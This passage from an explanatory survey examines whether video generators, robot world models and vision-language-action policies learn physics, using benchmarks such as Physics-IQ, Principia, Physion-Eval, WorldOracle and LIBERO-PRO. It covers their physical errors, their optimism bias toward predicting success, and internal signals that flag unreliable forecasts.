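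Rädsch and colleagues removed the stray movement and rewrote the prompts like exam questions, so that a person with the prompt and the starting frame could predict the outcome. They also changed the formula. The old one averaged each measure over all the clips before comparing it with the second takes, which gave some experiments more influence than others. The new one gives each clip its own score:

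$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\!\left(1, \frac{r_{\text{pixel}}}{v_{\text{pixel}}}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \min\!\left(1, \frac{v_k}{r_k}\right)\right]$$

Here $v_k$ is the overlap between the generated clip and the real film on one of the three movement measures, and $r_k$ is the overlap between the two real takes. If two takes of a chaotic experiment overlap by only 0.5, a generated clip that also reaches 0.5 therefore gets full marks. The pixel fraction is inverted because it uses error, where lower is better.

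These changes altered the ranking of six newer generators. Wan 2.2, an open model, fell from first place to third, P-Video fell from fourth to last, and xAI's Grok Imagine Video took the lead. Scores ranged from 25.3 to 34.8, still far below 100. They aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores because the formula is different.

In the audit, Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original test in a single run in October 2025 but averaged 12.7 in April 2026. Better prompts alone raised the April score to 25.3, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement. Rewriting a prompt doesn't change what a model has learned about physics, so Physics-IQ partly measures how well a model follows instructions about the camera.

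Comparing a generated video with one real film can also penalize physically correct motion, a weakness no audit can remove. A generated ball that bounces off a table leg at a slightly different angle from the real one loses points, even if its path obeys the laws of physics.

### Two blocks on a ramp

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, get around this problem by putting two objects in the same scene and comparing them with each other. In one of their tests, two blocks of different mass start at the same height on ramps with the same slope and surface. The acceleration of a sliding block is

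$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity, $\theta$ the angle of the ramp and $\mu$ the friction between block and ramp. Mass doesn't appear in the formula, so the blocks must arrive together. A program can check this without knowing the size of the blocks, the distance to the camera or the speed of the film. A clip of a single sliding block can look entirely plausible, and the error shows only when there is another block to compare it with.

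The other tests cover falling, bouncing, rolling, launching, pushing, pendulums and springs. Each has a relation of this kind. For example, if two identical balls fall from different heights, the ratio of the heights must equal the square of the ratio of the falling times. Thozhiyoor and colleagues filmed real scenes, erased the experimenter and the apparatus from the first frame, and gave generators that frame with a text prompt. They also edited some frames to vary the background and lighting, for a total of 529 scenes. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two quantities that should be equal, the score is

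$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}$$

If one block reaches the bottom after 20 frames and the other after 30, the score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. This measure is lenient, because a block can take 50% longer than it should and still get that score. The table gives the results for three of the eight tests and the average over all eight.

| Generator | Sliding blocks | Falling balls | Pushed blocks | Average of all eight |
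|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, 14B | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Wan 2.2, 5B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 14B | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 2B | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Real films | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

All six generators score around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used test of visual quality, so the weakest on physics looks about as good as the strongest. This counts against the third premise, because a generator can predict video well enough to look real while getting simple mechanics wrong.

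However, the averages mix gross failures, such as a ball that hovers in mid-air, with subtle ones, such as a block that arrives late. Before measuring anything, the program checks whether the objects move in roughly the right direction. The main text of *Principia* describes this as filtering out bad clips, but according to the appendix, a clip that fails the check gets a score of 0. Gross failures probably account for much of the shortfall. If every clip scored exactly 0.42, one of the two quantities would be nearly four times the other in each clip.

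The tests with launched balls and pushed blocks support the same conclusion. The score in these tests is the share of scenes in which the two distances come out in the right order. Guessing at random would score about 50%, but the best generator scored 25% with the launched balls and 7% with the pushed blocks. In many of these clips, the event probably didn't happen as it should. In one from Cosmos, the rolling balls jump on top of the blocks instead of pushing them.

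*Principia* also states that larger networks don't improve physical consistency, but its own figures contradict this. Going from 5 to 14 billion parameters doubled Wan's average score and raised its score on sliding blocks from 0.31 to 0.71. Cosmos gained less from an even larger increase in size, and got worse at bouncing balls. Wan's score on pushed blocks fell from 0.07 to 0.02, but it nearly always failed that test at both sizes. Size seems to help, but unevenly, and it clearly isn't the only factor, since the larger Wan model, which anyone can download, beat Google's Veo 3.1.

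### What viewers notice

Human viewers can catch errors for which nobody has written a formula, such as ice that grows as it melts. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gave five generators the first frame and a caption from each of 2,486 real videos that show a clear physical process. Ninety people with science or engineering degrees then looked for violations of physics in the generated clips. Two of them annotated each clip separately, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The annotators found at least one glitch in 83.3% of third-person clips and in 93.5% of first-person clips, which show kitchen tasks from the point of view of the person doing them. Kling 2.5 had the lowest rate in third person (73.8%) and Wan 2.2 in first person (83.5%).

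These percentages are high partly because a single glitch anywhere fails a clip. Clips averaged 1.3 glitches in third person and 1.6 in first person. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose scenes in which physics matters, so the rates don't apply to videos such as generated interviews. The experts annotated only generated clips, so their rate of false alarms on real films is unknown.

A separate experiment with 16 untrained viewers did include real films, and every generated clip in it contained glitches that the researchers considered clear. The viewers called real clips realistic more often than generated ones, by 25 to 37 percentage points for third-person clips and 48 to 62 for first-person clips, depending on the generator. The gap would have been 100 points if they had judged every clip correctly. Ordinary people evidently miss many errors in third-person clips, which may be one reason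 generators seem to understand physics better than they do.

In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) used a scale from 1 to 5 instead of pass or fail. They recruited 459 people to rate clips from eight generators and kept the ratings of the 352 who passed their quality checks. The largest Wan 2.2 model and Veo 3.1 tied for first with 3.28. Solid-body motion had the lowest average score (2.79), below fluids (3.08) and light and shadow (3.24). This fits the results from *Principia*, which tests only solid bodies. The *PhyGround* results look less bleak than those from *Physion-Eval* because a clip with one modest flaw can still earn a 3 or a 4.

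*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions about objects, actions and physics to find out where clips go wrong. For a scene in which mechanical grabbers drop a ball and a block onto pillows, a VLM might generate questions about whether there are two pillows, whether a grabber lets go of the ball, and whether the pillow dents when the ball lands. If the clip shows no ball, the answer to every question that depends on the ball is scored as no.

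Sora 2 got 95% on objects, 75% on actions and 69% on physics. Veo 3 got 98%, 78% and 68%. Cosmos 2.5, which Nvidia built to simulate the physical world, got only 46% on physics, the same as the general-purpose Wan 2.1. These physics figures are rough, because a VLM also answers the questions. The best VLM Pothiraj and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5, agreed with people on 88.4% of questions about objects but only 64.6% of questions about physics. It also tended to answer yes, so the true physics scores may well be lower.

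### How a film can look right and be wrong

Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes. The training objective rewards closely matching the original clip's appearance and has no term for physical constraints. Internet video is also full of common movements and cinematic edits but contains few clean demonstrations of physics.

A 2024 experiment supports this kind of explanation. Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulated films of simple mechanics, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models did well on movements within the range of the training films. Outside that range, they imitated the most similar training case instead of applying the underlying physical law. For example, a model trained only on slow and fast balls might turn a medium-speed ball into a slow or fast one.

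Motamed and colleagues take some encouragement from the same study, because it also showed that video models can learn specific physical laws if the dataset is large enough. The two findings are compatible, because more data widens the range of familiar cases, and within that range imitation can be as accurate as a formula. The two differ in unusual situations. Motamed and colleagues saw something similar with Google's Lumiere. When they gave it a film of a red pool table, the table turned green as soon as the generated part began, presumably because most pool tables are green.

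Accidents are a good test of whether video models learn physics, since they begin like routine activities and then go wrong. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 clips of real accidents and cooking errors. They cut each clip at the moment when the mishap becomes unavoidable, such as when a child running along a pavement begins to stumble. Two annotators marked this moment independently, and their timings differed by 0.03 seconds on average. The video models then had to continue each clip.

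On their own, the generators tended to return the scene to something routine. Peddi and colleagues then had a multimodal language model examine the same opening frames, with the help of vision tools, and describe what was about to go wrong. With that description in the prompt, the generators came closer to the recorded accident. The opening frames must therefore often have contained signs of the accident, and the generators could depict a fall once the prompt mentioned one. They mostly failed to continue the visible motion to its unusual outcome. The forecast came from a system built around a language model, the opposite of what the case for sensory prediction would suggest.

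*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the model has captured the dynamics of the scene, or because the prompt specified the fall. *PhyGround* can't separate these explanations, because its prompts state the outcome. For example, Lin and colleagues changed "A ball rolls across a table" by adding that the ball reaches the edge and falls off. This was reasonable, since a rolling ball might also stop and the raters needed something definite to check. But a high score then shows only that a generator can depict a fall, not that it would have predicted one without being told.

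*Principia* is more informative in this respect. Its prompts mention that the blocks slide and the balls bounce, but they don't reveal that the blocks must arrive together. Gemini Omni Flash's score of 0.85 on the sliding blocks is therefore decent evidence that it has learned something about sliding. Its score of 0.30 on the falling balls suggests that what it learned doesn't extend to gravity in general.

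### Registering an impossible event

A model might have learned regularities that the videos it generates violate. To test for these, researchers have borrowed a method from developmental psychology. Psychologists show infants two scenes that are identical except that one breaks a physical rule. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If infants look longer at this scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to reappear. With a video-prediction model, researchers can measure prediction error instead of looking time.

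In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues applied this method to V-JEPA, which predicts compressed descriptions of video rather than pixels. They used the trained encoder and predictor without adapting them to the task, and V-JEPA hadn't trained on any of the test films. They concluded that V-JEPA had learned intuitive physics from its pretraining. This result supports LeCun's argument more than any from the video generators, because V-JEPA is his own design and learned without captions.

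IntPhys 2, a later benchmark that Garrido also worked on, uses more complex simulated environments for this kind of test, because a model might pass a test with simple scenes using only a few coarse expectations. Some researchers now doubt that watching is enough to learn physics. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, cites both IntPhys 2 and Garrido's study.

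Detecting a violation is also easier than generating a video that obeys physics. With a pair of clips, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the model passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible clip, even if both errors are large. A model that has learned that objects persist, but nothing about acceleration, could pick out the clip with the vanishing ball but couldn't predict when a block will reach the bottom of a ramp. V-JEPA produces no frames, so it can't be given the *Principia* test. It may be more useful for judging generated videos. According to Rädsch and colleagues, other researchers have used V-JEPA 2 as a reward signal for video generators and have used Physics-IQ to check whether the physics improves.

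Researchers can also look inside the generators using a probe, a small model used to estimate a quantity, such as the strength of gravity, from a larger network's internal activity. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) uses simulated films of rolling, colliding and flying objects, for which every value is known exactly. To check that a probe detects physics and not appearance, the study also changes how the rolling scenes look, for instance by replacing the wooden floor with a checkerboard or the ball with a can.

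Thozhiyoor and colleagues say earlier probing studies suggest that video models encode three-dimensional structure and motion to some extent. Their own low scores are compatible with this, because a network may contain information that a probe can detect but not use it when generating the next frames. Some of that information may also come straight from the input, since tracking a falling ball through the opening frames is enough to work out the gravity.

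VLMs often misjudge whether a video obeys physics, even though textbooks explain at length why, for example, heavy and light blocks slide equally fast. Written knowledge of physics evidently doesn't help much if the model can't measure what happens in the video. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four VLMs lawful videos of two objects and simulated ones that broke the physical relation between them, and asked the models to pass or fail each one. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 66% of the time. It did well on springs (90%) and sliding blocks (84%), but got only 47% on rolling cylinders. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 55% of the time overall, where guessing would give about 50%. In the *Physion-Eval* experiment, Gemini 3.0 Pro missed the glitches in 74% of the flawed third-person clips and 90% of the first-person ones.

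### Is an impossible film a confabulation?

Most of the impossible clips in these tests are errors of depiction rather than confabulations. The ramp prompt asks for a video of two blocks sliding down, and the generator supplies one. If a block arrives late, the video depicts the motion wrongly, just as a painting can wrongly show a shadow falling towards the lamp.

Continuing a real film comes closer to confabulation, because the generated frames in Physics-IQ and *Dreaming in Distribution* represent what happened next to particular dominoes or a particular child. If someone used those frames as a forecast, the candle Runway generated would be a confabulation.

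Obeying physics wouldn't prevent this. Suppose the stumbling child in a generated clip regains her balance and runs on. Children often do, so the clip could pass every physics test in this section. It would still be a false forecast, and if the opening frames showed that she couldn't recover, the model had no adequate basis for it. Conversely, a clip in which a pillow fails to dent under a ball breaks the laws of physics, but it may correctly predict where the ball ends up, which could be all a robot needs.

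The clearest confabulations in these studies are verbal. One of the *Physion-Eval* clips shows a piece of ice that sprays water for no reason and grows as it melts. Asked what was wrong with the clip, Gemini 3.1 Pro described a faulty shadow that wasn't there. The same model gave the shadow of a teapot in a *PhyGround* clip the lowest possible mark, wrongly claiming that it rotated with the teapot, while human raters gave the shadow 4.3 out of 5. A video generator with a perfect score on *Principia* would not correct such answers unless its predictions also influenced what the language model writes.

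## When do world models for robots and games invent futures?

World models for robots and games take an action as well as an image as input, so their mistakes are easier to identify than a video generator's. If a model predicts what follows from a camera frame and a command to close the gripper, researchers can check the prediction by carrying out the same command in a simulator or on a real robot. A planner uses these predictions as forecasts to choose between actions, so an unfounded prediction is a confabulation.

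### Three ways for a forecast to fail

To find out when such forecasts fail, Hansen and Wang needed full control over what their model had seen. They built a dataset of 65,600 recorded runs, or 427 hours of video, covering 210 simulated tasks that include robot arms, walking figures, mazes and arcade games. The runs include expert play, random actions and people playing by pressing keys. Every recording includes the actions taken, and every task has a simulator that can show what would really have happened. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

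The dynamics network, which sits between the encoder and the decoder, produces each new block of numbers by starting from noise and removing it over a few steps, much as a diffusion model does. Hansen and Wang found three characteristic failures: one in the encoder and decoder, one in the dynamics network, and one that appears when the model chains many predictions together.

The encoder and decoder redrew the maze with another maze's walls before the model had predicted anything. Hansen and Wang measured this kind of error by encoding and decoding single frames and comparing the results with the originals. They used a standard score in decibels (dB), where every extra 10 dB means a tenth of the squared error. The model scored 38 dB on ten familiar tasks and 17 dB on the ten it had never seen, so its squared error was more than a hundred times as large on the unseen tasks.

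The dynamics network can also ignore the action. Hansen and Wang count actions as ignored if shuffling them raises the prediction error by less than 10%. On the unfamiliar tasks, shuffling raised the error by 12%, just above that threshold.

In long rollouts, the model invents events, such as a Pong ball teleporting back into play just after leaving the screen. Small errors always add up over a long rollout, but Hansen and Wang are interested in sudden, impossible events like this one. But they label a rollout "divergent" if it is no closer to the real frames than a frozen copy of the last frame would be, which doesn't distinguish these events from general blurring. On the unfamiliar tasks, the rollouts had about 17 times the squared error of a frozen frame.

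### Warning signals inside the model

Hansen and Wang also tested three possible signs that a forecast is about to go wrong. All three can be checked while the model is running, without extra training or knowledge of the right answer.

One is the re-encoding residual. A program decodes the predicted block $\hat z$ into a picture, encodes the picture again, and measures how far the result is from where it started:

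$$u_r = \lVert \hat{z} - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat{z})) \rVert$$

The round trip barely changes a familiar kind of scene but noticeably alters a corrupted one. Another signal is instability during denoising. At each step the network makes a new estimate of the finished block, and if the estimates still change a lot in the second half of the process, the past frames and the action have provided little information about what the block should contain.

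The last signal is disagreement between random seeds. The program repeats the prediction with the same past and action but different starting noise. *StressDream* (2026) explains that in a diffusion world model, the starting noise alone determines which future is generated when the past and action are fixed. Any difference between the results therefore shows which parts of the future the past and action don't determine in the model. The same principle applies when someone asks a chatbot a question several times and compares the answers.

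All three signals also rise when a lot is moving on screen, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the average amount of motion. After this adjustment, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with how badly the rollout went on 9,000 held-out sequences, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the signal puts the sequences in exactly the right order.

They also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed prediction has a higher warning value than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

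| Signal | Detects ignored actions | Detects rollouts no better than a frozen frame |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding residual | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Denoising instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Seed disagreement | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The right-hand column is weaker evidence for the signals than it looks, because the amount of motion does just as well. This is probably because a frozen frame is very hard to beat when little moves, so low motion by itself predicts the "divergent" label. Dividing the signals by motion builds this relationship into them. The correlation of 0.80 uses the same comparison with a frozen frame, so it probably also overstates how well the signals work. The left-hand column is better evidence, since there the signals beat motion by 0.07 to 0.09.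 These figures are also aggregated by task, so they mainly show that the signals identify tasks the model handles badly, which is easier than identifying when a particular rollout goes wrong.

### How much does missing data explain?

Hansen and Wang argue that all three failures happen because the training data has too few examples of some combinations of situations and actions. If so, adding examples of those combinations should make the failures rarer.

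The easiest way to fill these gaps is to sample the existing data more evenly. The 20 largest tasks, mostly Atari games, supplied 26% of the training frames, while the 20 smallest supplied 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training the model but sampled every task equally. The rollouts improved by 0.88 dB, or about 18% less squared error, and the predictions depended more on the actions. All three warning signals also fell.

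For the ten unfamiliar tasks, they collected 50 new runs per task in several ways and retrained the model on each set. They then let a planner use the model to play the tasks. In the table, 0 dB means the rollouts are as accurate as a frozen frame.

| New data | Rollout accuracy against a frozen frame (dB) | Planner's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 | 0.16 |
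| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen for a high warning signal | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert play | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All of the above | +4.0 | 0.39 |

Fifty runs of almost any kind were enough to make terrible forecasts useful. To choose actions using the warning signal, the re-encoding residual, the program predicted the results of several candidate plans and carried out the one with the highest residual. This led it to the situations the model handled worst. The method worked better than random actions and nearly as well as expert play, but each score averages only three attempts per task, so small differences are unreliable.

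The new data helped only when the encoder and decoder were also trained on it. When Hansen and Wang retrained just the dynamics network on the random runs, the rollouts stayed at −11.3 dB, presumably because the network was still working from wrongly drawn scenes. They also tested the encoder and decoder of the video generator Wan 2.1, which had been trained on several orders of magnitude more data and reconstructed the ten unfamiliar tasks at 36.6 dB without retraining. The wrong-maze failure therefore seems to come from training on too narrow a range of images.

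The amount of data explains much less than which situations and actions it covers. In the AUROC table, the number of training frames for a task was almost useless for predicting failure. Adding recordings of doing nothing made the forecasts far more accurate, but the planner did worse with them than with no new data because they contain no information about what actions do.

Put that way, the claim risks being impossible to refute, because almost any mistake could be blamed on some gap. It is informative only if filling a particular gap removes a particular failure. In these simulators, filling the gaps largely did remove the failures for a model of modest size. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the same holds for models with billions of parameters or for real robots, whose sensors are noisy and capture only part of their surroundings.

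### Grasps that succeed only in the forecast

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested larger models against real recordings. They filmed robots and people's bare hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers, and recorded the exact movements. A world model has to predict the rest of the film from only the first frame and the whole sequence of movements. Most of the 335 recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts, around 40% of which fail. They tested seven models, five on robots and three on hands, with Nvidia's Cosmos 3 in both groups.

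In one recording, a robot's gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and comes up empty. The model's predicted video starts from the same frame and follows the same movements, but in it the gripper lifts the fruit.

To score outcomes, a VLM lists what is true in the real frame at the end of each attempt, such as which plate the orange is on, and checks each statement against the predicted frame. On one of the two robots, the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 73 out of 100 over the first 30 seconds and 60 over the full recording. The other four scored 51 to 56 over the first 30 seconds and 33 to 42 over the full recording. This method inflates the scores because the list also includes objects that nobody touched. In a scene with three fruits, a model can be wrong about the only fruit that moved and still score 67.

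VLMs are also imperfect judges. Khose, Zhang and colleagues found that no single VLM reliably predicts whether a robot in a video completed its task. In *WorldOracle*, though, people who compared pairs of predictions agreed with the automatic scores 88% to 93% of the time.

The models predicted the arm's movement much better than its effect on objects. Cosmos 3 scored 89 for matching the real position of the robot's arm and 45 for the objects, while the older IRASim scored 79 and 29. Every model showed this gap on every robot and on human hands. The arm's path follows directly from the commands, but an object's path also depends on whether the fingers have a grip on it.

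*WorldOracle* doesn't report how often models predict success for attempts that failed, and some errors go the other way, as in one video where the model leaves open a drawer that the real robot closed. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, measured the tendency to predict success directly. They call it optimism bias and define it as the share of predictions that show the task succeeding when the given action should make it fail. They altered the movements in successful recordings, for instance so that the gripper holds too loosely or lets go too early.

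They attribute this to the training data. People who record robot demonstrations aim to show the task done properly, and they often discard failed attempts. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) likewise describes existing robot datasets as heavily biased towards success. A model can then learn that a cup rises after a gripper approaches it, with little in the data to show that this depends on the fingers closing in the right place.

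Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, put this into a short proof. Suppose the training data contains just one action for each starting situation $x$, namely the demonstrator's choice $\pi(x)$. Take any model $f(x, a)$ that predicts success or failure from the situation and the action. Now define a second model that never looks at the action:

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

Both models give identical answers on all the training data, so they have the same training error, and training can't favour the one that has learned what actions do. Good performance on the demonstrations is therefore no evidence that a network has learned this. Real networks don't necessarily learn to ignore actions, though, because they may pick up what an action does from similar situations elsewhere in the data.

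One of Yang and colleagues' comparisons fits this account. They tested Nvidia's DreamDojo model before and after extra training on demonstrations by a humanoid robot. This was the wrong kind of data for teaching the 2-billion-parameter version to predict failures. The share of failures it correctly showed as failures fell from 49% to 23%, even though the share of normal tasks it completed in its predictions rose from 14% to 92%. The 14-billion-parameter version did worse on failures, correctly showing 13% of them both before and after the training.

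These percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of 1/39, which suggests the test had about 39 cases. Yang and colleagues also assumed that their altered movements would fail. When Xu and colleagues ran similar alterations in a simulator, at a range of strengths, 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded, so some of the "optimistic" predictions in *MiraBench* may have been right.

Xu and colleagues avoided that problem by carrying out every altered sequence and recording what happened. They tested Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images along with a score for how well the task will go. On 484 sequences that failed, it predicted a score above one half about 80% of the time. Its average score was 0.602 for failures and 0.605 for successes, so the scores barely distinguished the two.

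They then trained the model further on altered demonstrations, including both the failures and the sequences that succeeded anyway. In four separate training runs, the share of failures with a high score fell to between 30% and 43%. In the main run, the AUROC for telling failures from successes rose from 0.50 to 0.74. However, the share of successful sequences wrongly marked as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%.

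The kind of failure in the training data made a large difference. In a shorter comparison, Xu and colleagues used 140 failures from either a robot policy's own attempts or altered demonstrations, and kept the other additions the same.

| Added failures | Average score for failing actions | Average score for successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| From the policy's own attempts | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
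| From altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy's own failures mostly made the model predict worse outcomes in general. The altered demonstrations are identical to a successful run up to a certain point, which may make it easier to learn which movement caused the failure. However, the two sets also differed in the types and timing of failures, so Xu and colleagues don't attribute the difference in results to the shared beginning alone.

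On a set of longer tasks, the same model gave a high score to only 2.5% of failing sequences, but it also marked 99.4% of successful ones as failures. A test containing only failures would have made it look accurate, just as a chatbot that answers every question with "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

The improvement carried over to a real robot arm moving a cup. Three people watched predicted videos of 15 sequences that had failed in reality, without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, 8 of the 15 videos looked like successes when the model had adapted to the scene using only successful demonstrations, and none did after training on failures. Training on failures didn't make the robots more capable in simulation, though, where average task success was 96.6%, compared with 96.8% after the ordinary extra training.

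This supports the data-coverage explanation, provided the data covers failures that look almost like successes. But Duan and colleagues had already included about 20% failed or clumsy attempts in one robot's training data, and the models still got many of that robot's outcomes wrong. Video may not show everything that determines whether a grasp holds. *WorldArena 2.0*, which tests models that predict touch as well as sight, points out that contact, force and slip can't be reliably inferred from vision. More footage therefore can't teach a model which of two identical-looking grasps will hold.

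### Does latent prediction escape the problem?

Latent prediction, LeCun's alternative to video generators, might avoid inventing futures because it doesn't have to fill in every detail of a frame. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) tests this on DINO-WM, a latent world model that LeCun co-authored. Its fixed image encoder divides each frame into 196 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, called a token. The model then predicts the next frame's tokens. Alrasheed and colleagues use a decoder only to see what the predictions look like.

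The predictions still go wrong. In a simulated maze, the predicted agent and the real one start out together, but by the seventeenth step the predicted agent is in a part of the maze that the real one never visits. The prediction is ordinary for that maze, so nothing in it looks suspicious. Because it is latent, the mistake stays hidden until someone decodes the prediction or compares it with what really happened.

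Errors become more concentrated as a rollout goes on. In single-step predictions, the 20% of tokens that look most suspicious contain about a third of the total error. Deep in a rollout, they contain over 80%. Most of the scene is still right at that point, but a few patches, such as those around the agent, are badly wrong.

To find such errors without labelled examples, Alrasheed and colleagues train a small separate network on real pairs of consecutive frames. They add random noise to the tokens that describe the second frame, and the network learns which way to move each token to recover a realistic successor to the first. They then give the trained network a prediction from the world model. If it proposes large corrections, the prediction is probably wrong, and the tokens with the largest corrections show where.

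The detector's AUROC was 0.80 in a simple environment with a wall and 0.69 in the maze. An AUROC of 0.80 means that a randomly chosen bad prediction gets a higher warning value than a randomly chosen good one four times out of five. If the warning values of good and bad predictions follow bell curves of equal width, such a detector can catch 72% of the bad predictions while also flagging 28% of the good ones. If only 5% of predictions are bad, about seven out of eight alarms will then be false.

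Alrasheed and colleagues label a prediction as hallucinated if its error is above the median, so half of all predictions count as hallucinations by definition. Their results therefore show only that a detector can partly separate DINO-WM's worse predictions from its better ones, not how often the model invents a future.

The network can also correct predictions by moving the suspicious tokens in the direction it proposes. A single correction reduced the error by 6.4% in the environment with the wall and by 3.0% in the maze. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the gains are limited because the network can only pull an impossible state, such as an agent halfway inside a wall, back towards a possible one. It can't correct a prediction that puts the agent in the wrong corridor, because that state is also possible.

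Latent models may also share the bias towards success, since leaving out pixels doesn't supply missing examples of failure. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents a latent world model for robots and adds failures to its training data from the start, so that its predictions of mistakes don't revert to success. The failures come from deliberate disturbances in a simulator and from half-trained robot policies.

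### A confident picture in spite of the warning

The detector in *MEND* is a separate network, but Hansen and Wang's signals come from the world model itself. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), Alrasheed and colleagues describe a related system, C3, that trains a small probe to read a video model's internal activity and estimate how reliable each patch of the picture is. When inputs are unlike the training data, C3 can mark the regions the model has made up. World models thus contain usable information about where their predictions are likely to be wrong.

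Even when different seeds predict very different positions for the Pong ball, each forecast still shows the ball in one definite place. A model can therefore contain a sign of its own ignorance that doesn't appear in its forecast. That sign makes a difference only if engineers add something that reads it and acts on it, for example by having the robot look again.

Hansen and Wang's model learned from hundreds of hours of video with every action recorded, which is about as close as current training comes to what advocates of world models ask for. In unfamiliar situations, it still produced a specific future without an adequate basis. This counts against the idea that sensory prediction alone makes a model less prone to confabulation.

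These signals can also mislead. Disagreement between seeds rises when several futures are possible, as with the ball behind the screen, so a high value doesn't always mean that the model lacks training. Disagreement can also stay low when the model is wrong. Suppose a model has learned from successful demonstrations that grippers come up holding fruit. Every seed will then show the fruit in the gripper, even when the exact position of the fingers rules that out. The *MEND* detector will probably miss this error too, because fruit in a gripper is a familiar image and should survive re-encoding. Alrasheed and colleagues built a second detector to check whether a predicted change fits the action taken, but its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance.

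## Do robot policies check that what they act on is there?

A robot with a world model can compare the predicted outcomes of different actions before it moves. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) don't do this, because they learn only to imitate demonstrated movements. Testing them can therefore show whether linking sight to movement is enough, without prediction, to make a model act on what is in front of it. A smaller group, called world action models, also learns to predict upcoming frames, so comparing the two kinds can show whether prediction helps.

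### A grasp at empty air

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Leading VLAs complete over 90% of them. But the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted slightly, so a model can score well by repeating what it learned in training.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the scenes to test how much robot policies replay learned movements. When they took the salad dressing away, the arm still went to where the bottle usually stands and closed its gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. They also replaced the instruction with gibberish such as "xxx", and the arm made nearly the same movements as before.

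These are individual examples without rates, but there are figures for moved objects. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, two widely used VLAs, fell to zero when an object was moved slightly more than 0.2 units from its usual position. The success rate of the stronger π0.5 didn't reach zero until about 0.4 units.

An arm that aims at a memorised position would produce all of these results, and LIBERO makes positions easy to memorise. *ManipScope* (2026) points out that in the ten tasks about picking up a particular object, the target is always in one of two places. A model can therefore learn to treat an object's name as a position. LIBERO-PRO can't rule out that VLAs trained in more varied scenes would behave better.

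### Scenes that give away the task

Gibberish instructions make little difference for a similar reason. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA without ever giving it the instructions. On 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a version that did get them.

This is possible because of how people collect robot data. They set up a scene for one task and repeat the task many times, so a cabinet in the picture nearly always means "open the cabinet". Lian and colleagues express the problem as an inequality:

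$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction $\ell$ that remains once the image $v$ is known. The left side is how much the instruction helps predict the action $a$ once the image is known. If every scene has only one task, the right side is zero, so the left side is zero too. A model that ignores the instruction then fits the training data as well as one that uses it.

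LIBERO has four groups of tasks. In three of them, each scene has only one task, and the version without instructions scored 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0%, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% with instructions. In the fourth group, ten tasks share one kitchen layout, and success fell from 97.4% with instructions to 9.8% without them, about what a robot would score by always doing the same task.

The argument also applies to missing objects. If the object is present in every demonstration, a model that checks for it and one that doesn't can make identical movements on all the training data, and so have the same training error. The same was true of the two world models in Xu and colleagues' proof, one of which ignored the action.

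Lian and colleagues' remedy is a training term that rewards movements that make the instruction easier to infer than it is from the image alone. In SimplerEnv, another simulated test, it raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. The term ties movements more closely to instructions, but a policy told to pick up the salad dressing can't tell from the instruction whether any is there.

### Does predicting the next frames help?

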